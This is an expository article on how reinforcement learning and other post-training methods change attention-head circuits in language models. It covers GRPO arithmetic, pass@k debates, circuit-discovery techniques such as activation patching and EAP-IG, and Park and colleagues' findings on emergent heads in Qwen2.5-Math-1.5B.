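# How reinforcement learning changes the reasoning circuits of language models

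## Circuits, attention heads and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then train it further to follow instructions or solve problems (post-training). Much of these models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model writes answers and an automatic check rewards the correct ones.

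Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour by the computation inside it, want to know how these changes affect that computation. A model that solves more problems after training may have acquired new mechanisms, or its existing mechanisms may act more strongly or more often.

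### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, and each of these components reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it.

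An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and each earlier one. It compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream after a final projection:

$$\text{head}(X)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_q)(XW_k)^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)XW_vW_o$$

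Here $X$ holds the normalised residual stream at all positions, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and training adjusts the four $W$ matrices. After training, one head may put nearly all its attention on the previous token, while another may put it on earlier copies of the current token. Researchers name heads by layer and number, so L18H19 is head 19 in layer 18. Even a small model such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has hundreds of heads, with 12 in each of its 28 layers.

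The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original size. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, one raw score per token, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A solution of 6,000 tokens therefore takes about 6,000 passes, and each new token becomes input to all later passes.

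### What a circuit is

The residual stream is a sum, so researchers can separate it into its terms. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, write the input to any attention or MLP block as the original token vectors plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Each term is a connection, or edge, from an earlier component to a later one, so the whole model can be represented as a directed graph.

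In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) use a finer graph whose nodes are the individual attention heads, the MLPs, the input embeddings and the output logits. They define a circuit as a subgraph selected to explain a specific behaviour. The researcher chooses the behaviour, scores the edges by their estimated effect on it, and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

The classic example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification and traced the model's behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence and reduce the attention that later heads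 give to "John". The last group, called name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers disabled the name movers, backup heads took over part of the copying, which shows that a component's importance can depend on which others are active.

That task has a fixed template and one correct next token. A competition math problem has neither, so a circuit for "reasoning" is harder to identify.

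### Four kinds of post-training

Most post-training methods share one form of update, which Zhang and colleagues take over from earlier work. The algorithm takes a response $o$ to a question $q$ and changes the weights so as to raise or lower the log-probability of each token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t} w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for a token, and $w_t$ is a weight. The methods differ in the source of $o$ and in what determines $w_t$.

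In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the text comes from outside the model and every token gets the same positive weight, so the model learns to reproduce the example, including its wording. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. The standard SFT run used one written solution per problem, while the reinforcement learning run used only the final answer.

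Distillation is SFT on text that a stronger model wrote, usually long reasoning traces. For instance, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on the output of DeepSeek-R1. SFT, including distillation, can train a model on text it would almost never have produced on its own.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. People or another model supply the preferences, normally before training starts. The preferred response gets a positive weight and the rejected one a negative weight. Both weights are larger in magnitude when the model still favors the rejected response, relative to a frozen reference copy. Standard DPO samples no new responses during training. The preferences only rank the two responses against each other, so both may be incorrect.

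Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own answers throughout training. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Nobody supplies a solution. The algorithm still has to turn rewards into weights, and what it needs is a measure of how much better an answer did than expected, the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula as

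$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model samples 16 answers and 4 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. In the usual setup, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a clumsy step in a correct solution gains probability along with the good ones. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If none is correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes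 nothing to the reward-driven update. Cai and colleagues call such a set of answers a zero-advantage group.

### New ability or reliable old ability

Accuracy on a single attempt, pass@1, mixes up two things: whether a model can solve a problem at all, and how often it does. Researchers separate them with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. From $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, the standard estimate, as Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give it, is

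$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct answers out of 16, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.73. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is only 0.01, but at $k=256$ it has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@$k$ to argue that current RLVR makes existing ability more reliable but adds no new reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models before and after RLVR on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine points at $k=128$. Lucky guesses seem to explain little of this. In a manual check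 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that the starting model solved, 24 had at least one sound chain of reasoning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) give the strongest reply, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, because they controlled what their models had learned beforehand. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO, and counted an answer only if every step was right. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, as Yue, Chen and colleagues would predict. On problems of 11 to 20 operations, pass@128 rose too, provided the GRPO training problems had 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond the pretraining range.

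The result shows that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, but these were tiny models on artificial problems, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice. The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why the difficulty of the training problems matters so much. If the model never samples a complete correct solution, there is nothing to reward.

Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that it teaches a model to compose functions it had learned only separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement on chained problems of three to five parts unless the earlier SFT data had included two-part chains. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these results. In synthetic tasks with three small models, checkpoints that reliably performed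 each individual skill could still fail to improve when training never sampled a whole solution. A modest amount of supervised training on composition beforehand made large gains possible. Qu therefore distinguishes between amplifying solutions the model already samples, composing skills it has, and acquiring skills it lacks.

Other replies are less convincing. Bansal and colleagues blame the SFT stage. In their 1-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning straight after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. But the mathematics runs that Yue and colleagues analysed also skipped SFT, and the starting models still outperformed the trained ones at large $k$. Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, but they used a small number of teacher-written solutions before each round of reinforcement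 learning. Plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points in the same experiments. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to answer questions by chained searches. Within 64 attempts, it solved 81 of 100 test questions after training and 77 before, gaining five and losing one. On mathematics, which they left out of the training, it gained three and lost three, so part of the search result may be sampling noise.

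These pass@k comparisons do not examine the model's internals. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes a step closer by examining where in the text the gain arises. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, GRPO had raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the starting model generate answers, substituting the trained model's first-choice token only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, brought pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain, and lengthened the average answer from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200. Forcing the starting model to open with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain without changing any weights. When the researchers instead inserted the starting model's own first choice at the same positions, after the same opening, pass@1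 reached only 14.7%.

### What "a new circuit emerged" could mean

Park and colleagues call an attention head emergent if it is active in the post-trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's. Four different changes, in the model or in how it is measured, could make a head meet this definition.

1. New components take part. A head that contributed nothing to the behaviour before training now does necessary work in it. This is the strongest reading, and the closest to a new mechanism.
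2. Old components get stronger. The head already did the same job, but its output was small or other components drowned it out. Training raised its effect past the threshold for inclusion.
3. Old components are triggered in new situations. The head computes what it always did, and the trained model now writes text that sets it off. The "Alright" experiment shows that a different first word is enough to make unchanged weights solve more problems.
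4. Only the extracted graph changed. A circuit keeps the top-scoring edges and drops the rest, so a small shift in the scores, or a different set of prompts, can bring in a head whose role in the model is the same as before.

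## How a reasoning circuit is found and compared across training

To decide whether a head is emergent, researchers compare two extracted circuits, one from the starting model and one from the trained model. They extract both in roughly the same way. They choose a behaviour, build pairs of inputs, choose a metric for the behaviour, score the model's edges, keep the highest-scoring ones, and test whether those edges are enough to reproduce the behaviour. A different choice at any of these steps can change which heads are in the circuit.

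### Choosing the inputs and the metric

Each pair has a clean input that produces the behaviour and a corrupted input that is as similar as possible but does not produce it. For indirect object identification, the clean input might be the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. Changing its second "John" to "Anne" gives a corrupted input of the same length, for which "Mary" and "John" are equally good completions. A common metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is high on the clean input and near zero on the corrupted one.

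The circuit can explain only the difference between the two inputs. A head that tracks English grammar does the same thing on both inputs, so it scores close to zero even if the model could not answer without it.

Researchers normally average the scores over many pairs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that averaging assumes the model uses a single mechanism for the whole task. If a model solves some problems by algebra and others by trying small numbers, the average combines two mechanisms into one graph that may describe neither. This is a bigger concern for competition mathematics than for sentences built from one template.

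### Activation patching

Activation patching measures the causal effect of an edge directly. The researcher runs the model on both inputs and stores the activations. Then the researcher runs the clean input again, overwriting one edge with its value from the corrupted run. The importance of the edge is the size of the resulting change in the metric:

$$M(x)-M(x\mid e\leftarrow e')$$

Here $M$ is the metric, $x$ is the clean input, and $e$ and $e'$ are the edge's values on the clean and corrupted inputs. Interpretability researchers call this direction noising. Denoising instead starts from the corrupted run and inserts one clean value to see how much of the behaviour comes back. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) treats noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency.

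This method takes a lot of computation because each edge needs its own forward pass on each input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has over 180,000 when counted the same way, with separate query, key and value inputs for every head.

### EAP and EAP-IG

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these passes with a gradient. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses a first-order Taylor approximation. For a small change in an activation, the metric changes by roughly the size of the change times the slope:

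$$M(x)-M(x\mid e\leftarrow e')\approx (e-e')^\top\frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial e}$$

Two forward passes give every $e$ and $e'$, and one backward pass gives every slope, so the number of passes no longer grows with the number of edges.

Zhang and colleagues use a variant with no corrupted input. They set the corrupted value to zero, so the score of an edge that carries output $O$ into a later input $H$ becomes $-\langle\nabla_H\mathcal{L},O\rangle$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the edge carried nothing.

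EAP can approximate real patching effects poorly. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, its scores explained only about a quarter of the variance in those effects ($R^2=0.27$). On two of the three tasks that Syed and colleagues tried, EAP still recovered the published circuits better than a slower search that used real patching, so it may rank edges usefully even when individual scores are inaccurate.

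Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced where the error comes from. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, then

$$\text{true effect}-\text{estimate}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta+\text{a smaller remainder}$$

Most of this curvature comes from how later layers respond to the patch, so you can learn little about the error by looking only at the patched component. One extra backward pass gives the quadratic term. If that term is about as large as the original estimate, the estimate may have the wrong size or sign. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

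EAP fails completely where the slope is zero. This always happens on the clean run with a popular metric, the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its patched output. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced, avoids the problem by averaging gradients along a path between the two inputs. Park and colleagues use it in this form:

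$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z_u-z'_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_v M\!\left(x'+\tfrac{k}{K}(x-x')\right)$$

$z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the clean and corrupted inputs, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of component $v$. The path runs from the corrupted token vectors $x'$ to the clean ones $x$ in $K$ steps. All edges use the same interpolated inputs, so the method takes $K$ backward passes for the whole model.

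### A toy example with two heads

These methods can disagree even on a model with just two heads, $a$ and $b$, whose output is $\min(1,a+b)$. Both heads and the output are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input.

| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising (remove from the clean run) | 0 | 0 | 1 when removed together |
| Denoising (add to the corrupted run) | 1 | 1 | 1 when added together |
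| EAP, gradient at the clean input | 0 | 0 | 0 as a sum |
| EAP-IG | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 as a sum |

Suppose heads $a$ and $b$ are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the output is $\min(1,a+b)$. Removing $a$ from the clean run leaves the output unchanged at $\min(1,0+1)=1$. Adding $a$ to the corrupted run fully restores the output, since $\min(1,1+0)=1$. At the clean input, $a+b=2$ is above the ceiling of 1, so a small change in either head has no effect and the gradient is 0. EAP-IG raises both heads from 0 to 1 together. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each head scores 0.5. With five steps, the computed score would be 0.4, because two of the five points fall in the first half.

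EAP's score of 0 is correct here as an estimate of noising, since removing one head doesn't change the output. Head $b$ compensates for the loss of $a$, and this redundancy makes even exact patching of single heads miss both. Saturation is a separate problem that affects only the gradient. In a model with a single head and output $\min(1,2a)$, removing $a$ takes the output from 1 to 0, but the output is flat around $a=1$, so EAP still gives 0. EAP-IG gives the correct score of 1.

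Redundancy makes the effect of a head hard to measure in real models too. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched groups of heads in GPT-2's indirect object circuit, removing the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74, but removing the primary name movers had an effect of only 0.14 because the backups took over. They then repeated the measurement while holding various sets of later heads at their clean values, which prevented this compensation. The effect was now 1.16 for the primaries and 0.60 for the backups. Holding heads at their clean values would not help in the toy model, because $b$ is already fully active on the clean input, so the researcher has to remove both heads together.

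*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports a similar problem with single heads. Inserting activations from a run with step-by-step reasoning into a run without it, one head at a time, did not meaningfully shift the output towards reasoning. The study therefore patches its top heads together. As controls, it also patches in activations from other questions and random activations, because overwriting many heads at once can shift a model's output for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

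### Selecting edges and testing faithfulness

After scoring, the researcher keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges and discards components that no longer have any connections. Park and colleagues keep 5,000 edges and then simplify the graph with a score threshold of 0.1. In a model with more than 180,000 edges, 5,000 is less than 3%, so many edges rank just below the cutoff.

The scores are only estimates, so the selected edges need a test as a group. The researcher leaves the circuit's edges at their clean values, overwrites all the others with corrupted values, and computes

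$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{M_{\text{circuit}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. The value can exceed 1 if some of the removed edges suppressed the behaviour.

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, but a sufficient circuit may not be necessary. In the toy model, $a$ alone and $b$ alone each have a faithfulness of 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore add a measure called kill, the share of the behaviour lost when the researcher corrupts only the circuit. Kill is 0 for $a$ alone and 1 for $a$ and $b$ together. They also subtract the average damage to other tasks, since removing a general-purpose head harms performance across tasks.

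The effect of ablating a head also depends on what replaces its output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which removes all of it, including any constant part that later layers rely on. Mean ablation sets it to its average over other prompts, which removes only the part that varies. Park and colleagues chose zero ablation because mathematics problems vary so much in length and content that they could not build a good average. In a pilot with a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean ablation of five reasoning heads lowered accuracy from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean ablation of five heads from the starting model's circuit, so the test did not distinguish the two groups. They therefore treat a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them. This limit is sensible because the drop may come partly from giving later layers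 inputs that never occur in normal use.

### Why long solutions are harder

Mueller and colleagues (2025) built MIB, a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods on four tasks and five models. But good results on standard tasks may not carry over to long solutions. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that almost all mechanistic interpretability literature uses tasks with a one-token answer.

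The circuit for a one-token answer lies inside a single forward pass. In a long solution, an attention head can affect the final answer in two ways. It can pass information forward through the activations, or it can change which token the model generates, and that token becomes input to every later pass. The software samples each token from the model's probabilities, and an ordinary gradient cannot flow back through this sampling step.

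A circuit extracted from a fixed solution can miss a head that improves accuracy by changing what the model writes. Suppose a head's only effect is to raise the chance that the model writes "Wait" after its first result from 2% to 20%. Suppose also that solutions with "Wait" are correct 60% of the time and solutions without it 30%. The head then adds $0.18\times0.30$, or 5.4 percentage points, to the model's accuracy. If a researcher extracts a circuit for the final number from one finished solution, with its text held fixed, the head will score near zero because it can no longer affect whether the text contains "Wait".

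*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) makes the same criticism of methods that attribute each generated token separately. It proposes a graph that traces influence from the prompt through the intermediate tokens to the answer. Because the graph's nodes are tokens, it shows which written steps mattered but not which attention heads were involved.

Tasks also differ in how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off after each token and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checkable puzzles. After training, the average difference was below 0.1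 on their scale for 18 of the tasks, so the written steps had little influence on the answer. On tasks where the reasoning scored low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. A circuit for the answer can work largely without the written steps on such tasks, but researchers have to check this first.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, criticise existing methods for treating a circuit as the same at every token position. In a reasoning trace thousands of tokens long, an attention head could copy a number at one position and help check a sign at another, and a single score for the head would merge the two roles.

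### Circuits across a chain of thought

The simplest remedy is to hold the text constant and study selected tokens in it. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for logic puzzles with a regular format. The corrupted prompt changes a fact or a rule so that a different premise becomes the right next choice. Patching at the changed words locates heads that read the fact, and patching at the token just before the choice locates heads that select the premise. The method requires knowing in advance where each kind of step occurs, which is harder in a free-form solution.

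Other studies target more than one token. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* distinguishes between measuring each next token separately and measuring the probability of the whole answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds a circuit for each sentence from a few selected tokens. It discards tokens the model was nearly certain about, assuming they contribute little to the reasoning. These approaches make long solutions practical to analyse, but they keep the text fixed, so they would still miss the head that triggers "Wait".

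Zhang and colleagues use a loss over part of the model's own solution. They let a model answer, keep the first tokens, and compute the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to them:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t\mid q,s_{<t})$$

$T$ ranges from 3% to 50% of the average solution length. The comparison includes only questions that both the starting model and the trained model answer correctly, with solutions of similar length, which makes it fairer. This filter also excludes every problem the model learned to solve during training, where a new mechanism would be most likely to appear. Each model processes its own text, so a difference in scores may come from different weights or different wording.

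Park and colleagues build their clean and corrupted inputs from the opening words of answers. For the trained model, the clean input contains an opening such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted input contains an opening typical of the starting model, such as "To determine the molecular". For the starting model, they swap the two. The resulting circuits capture differences between the two styles of opening, which may include ways of starting a sentence as well as solving a problem. The swap alone could make some heads appear emergent, since the two models receive different clean inputs.

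A more ambitious proposal includes the sampling itself. It borrows the policy gradient, the identity that reinforcement learning uses to differentiate an average reward through random choices. Each edge gets a dial $z_e$ that mixes its clean and corrupted values, $z_e e+(1-z_e)e'$. With the dials at some setting $z$, the model samples a solution $y$ to question $q$, which earns the usual reward $R(y)$ of 1 or 0. Then

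$$\nabla_z\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_z}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_z}\!\left[R(y)\sum_t\nabla_z\log p_z(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})\right]$$

As in EAP-IG, the researcher averages this gradient over dial settings between 0 and 1. The head that triggers "Wait" would now get credit, because turning up its dial makes the word more likely, and solutions that contain the word earn the reward more often.

The estimate is likely to be noisy, because a single reward of 0 or 1 multiplies a sum over thousands of tokens. The researcher also needs a corrupted counterpart for text that the model is still writing, unless they use zero or an average as the corrupted value. The proposal did not include an implementation, so it is unclear whether estimates for long solutions can be stable with an acceptable amount of compute.

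### Screening heads by attention pattern

Ranking heads by where they attend takes less computation than scoring edges. In *From Reasoning to Answer* (September 2025), Zhang, Lin and colleagues applied this approach to three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models write their reasoning first and then a separate answer. The researchers averaged each head's attention from answer tokens to reasoning tokens, using 100 samples per dataset, and examined the ten highest-ranked heads in each model.

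These heads, named Reasoning-Focus Heads in the study, lie mostly in the middle layers: 8 to 16 in the Llama-based 8B model, 14 to 22 in the 7B Qwen model and 12 to 20 in the 1.5B one. In plots of individual heads, the attention often moves along the reasoning as the model writes its answer, and frequently stops near words such as "wait" that mark a check or a new attempt. The heads overlap little with two known types, induction heads and retrieval heads, which find and copy earlier material.

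Some early heads also ranked high simply because they spread their attention widely and the reasoning is the longest part of the text. Head 22 in layer 0 of the Llama-based model, for example, attends almost evenly to earlier punctuation and prepositions. A high ranking also does not prove that the answer depends on a head, since a head can attend to a token without moving useful information from it. The researchers therefore patched the activations of key reasoning tokens in a controlled task and found that this could flip the final answer. This result supports a flow of information from reasoning to answer, though it tests the tokens rather than the individual heads.

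The study lists only candidate effects of reinforcement learning. The three distilled models did not undergo reinforcement learning themselves. The attention analysis also covers only distilled models, so the Llama and Qwen models they started from may already have had the same heads.

### Feature circuits

One attention head can do several unrelated jobs, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to find better units for explaining a model. An SAE is a separate network that learns to express an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so researchers can replace the MLP with it and trace the computation through its features. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes attribution graphs whose nodes are SAE features for concepts such as refusal,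 translation or grammar checking.

The main obstacle to comparing full feature circuits across training is the compute needed to train a dictionary for every layer and component at every checkpoint. Park and colleagues therefore ran their feature analysis on only one pair, Llama-3.1-8B and the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for which other researchers had already released residual-stream SAEs. They treated each attention and MLP block as a single unit. After distillation, attention in layer 0 and the residual stream in the middle and later layers accounted for a larger share of the attribution scores.

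Park and colleagues also had no fixed way to match features between the models, because each model's SAE has its own dictionary. They had to add up the scores within each layer and component, which lost most of the detail that makes features attractive. Using a single SAE for both models would keep the features aligned, but an SAE trained on the starting model may have no feature for something that appeared later in training.

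### Comparing two circuits

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count the heads or edges they share or, as Park and colleagues do, to pick out the emergent heads. High overlap between two faithful circuits suggests that training reused existing machinery, although shared heads could still carry different information. Low overlap is much weaker evidence of change. The same unchanged toy model has two perfectly faithful circuits, $a$ alone and $b$ alone, which share no heads. In real models too, repeating an extraction can produce different edges. Fixing the circuit size adds another artefact, because each edge that enters the top 5,000 pushes another out.

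Running the starting model's circuit inside the trained model is more informative than counting the edges the two models' circuits share. If the old circuit is still highly faithful in the trained model, training did not make new edges necessary, even if extracting a circuit from the trained model ranks some of them higher.

Changes in score avoid the hard cut between in and out. Park and colleagues add up the scores of each head's outgoing edges, scale the totals so that all heads together sum to 1, and compute

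$$E=\frac{I_{\text{after}}-I_{\text{before}}}{I_{\text{after}}+I_{\text{before}}+\varepsilon}$$

where $I$ is a head's share and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. The result runs from $-1$ to $1$, but it does not show how much a head matters. A head that goes from nothing to 0.01% of the total gets about 0.99, almost the maximum. Their calculation also uses only edges that passed the threshold, so a head just below the cut counts as zero.

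Shares can also shift for heads that did not change. Suppose head $b$ of the toy model always outputs 0 before training. EAP-IG then scores $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0. If training makes $b$ output 1 on the clean input, both heads score 0.5. $E$ is about $+1$ for $b$ and $-0.33$ for $a$, although $a$ has not changed. The distortion is even larger under noising, because the score of $a$ falls from 1 to 0.

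Cross-model patching compares two models by intervening on their activations instead of comparing their graphs. *Weight Patching* (2026) defines it as giving both models the same input and copying chosen activations from the trained model into the starting model's run. If the starting model then behaves more like the trained one, those activations are sufficient for part of the change. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether they are necessary for the trained model's behavior. The two models must have the same architecture. It also helps that one was trained from the other, because their activations are then likely to use similar directions for similar information.

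When applied to fixed text, this technique also misses effects that pass through the tokens a model writes. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) therefore patches during free generation to measure effects on whole solutions. It swaps only an eight-dimensional component of a layer's activations, chosen to separate a thinking mode from a non-thinking mode, between the original and trained models. The study measures what share of the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning the trained model loses when given the original model's component, and what share of it the original model gains when given the trained model's.

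A successful activation patch does not show which weights training changed. A late head's output can change because an earlier layer gives it different input, and copying that output would transfer the improvement even if the head's own weights had stayed the same. Copying the entire residual stream after the last layer transfers nearly all of the improvement without showing where in the model it came from. *Weight Patching* therefore treats activation patching as a way to find where information takes effect during a run, and swaps the weights themselves to look for the source.

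## Attention heads that come and go during GRPO

Park and colleagues (September 2025, later revised) make the most direct claim that post-training gives a model new reasoning heads. They extracted circuits repeatedly during training to see when each head entered the circuit and how long it stayed. They concluded that SFT and distillation add a large set of lasting heads, while under GRPO a few heads enter at a time and those that raise the reward remain.

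Park and colleagues describe "novel, functionally specialized attention heads" in their abstract, but they write that GRPO mostly makes better use of pathways the model already had. Their case for new heads therefore depends largely on SFT and distillation. Their distinctive claim about GRPO is that its heads keep changing.

### Training runs and circuits

The researchers started their main experiments from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a math model from Alibaba with 336 attention heads. (In the appendix they write that GRPO started from the instruction-tuned version, but they use the plain name in the tables and figures.) They trained one copy by SFT on OpenR1-Math-220k, which contains math problems with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They trained another by GRPO on the same problems, sampling 16 answers per question, and ran GRPO a second time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The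 learning rate, which scales the size of each weight update, was $4\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for the main GRPO run.

Circuits were extracted with EAP-IG every 100 training steps, using the 30 problems of AIME'24 and problems from the AMC, an easier contest that qualifies students for AIME. Every extraction used the same limit of 5,000 edges and the same threshold of 0.1.

They repeated both kinds of training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Meta. They also analysed models that other teams had trained: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen in 1.5B and 7B sizes, and Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first.

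### Which heads stayed

The starting model's AIME'24 circuit contains 56 heads. The researchers found 32 emergent heads after distillation and 34 after SFT, but only 19 after GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k and 20 after GRPO on GSM8K. About two-thirds of the original heads and all of the original MLPs remained in the circuit after distillation, so even distillation mostly added heads to the existing circuit.

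Under SFT, about half of the emergent heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most were still in the circuit at the end. They cluster in the middle and late layers in Qwen but lie in the early and middle layers in Llama. Park and colleagues tentatively attribute the placement in Llama to its weaker arithmetic before training.

During GRPO, the number of emergent heads rose and fell roughly in step with the accuracy reward, and heads that appeared early often dropped out later. By step 2,500 the circuit had only one emergent head, so the list of 19 emergent heads probably includes every one that appeared at any checkpoint. On Llama, many more heads emerged under GRPO, and their number also fluctuated with the reward.

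Park and colleagues interpret this turnover as a search, in which a head entering the circuit is like a trial of a new strategy, and training drops the head if the reward does not improve. They connect this with reports that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's weights. But GRPO affects heads only through gradual changes to the weights, and has no step that switches on a head and tests it. The idea of a search therefore describes the extracted circuits, and it needs separate evidence that heads in the circuit help the reward and heads outside it do not.

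Models with more emergent heads were also not necessarily better. After SFT, the newly missed problems outnumbered the newly solved ones. Within 200 steps, GRPO on GSM8K raised scores on AIME'24 from 13.3 to about 20, on AMC from 38.6 to about 43, and on MATH, a broader set of competition problems, from 56 to about 67, but later checkpoints lost part of these gains. With OpenR1-Math-220k, accuracy on AIME varied widely between checkpoints.

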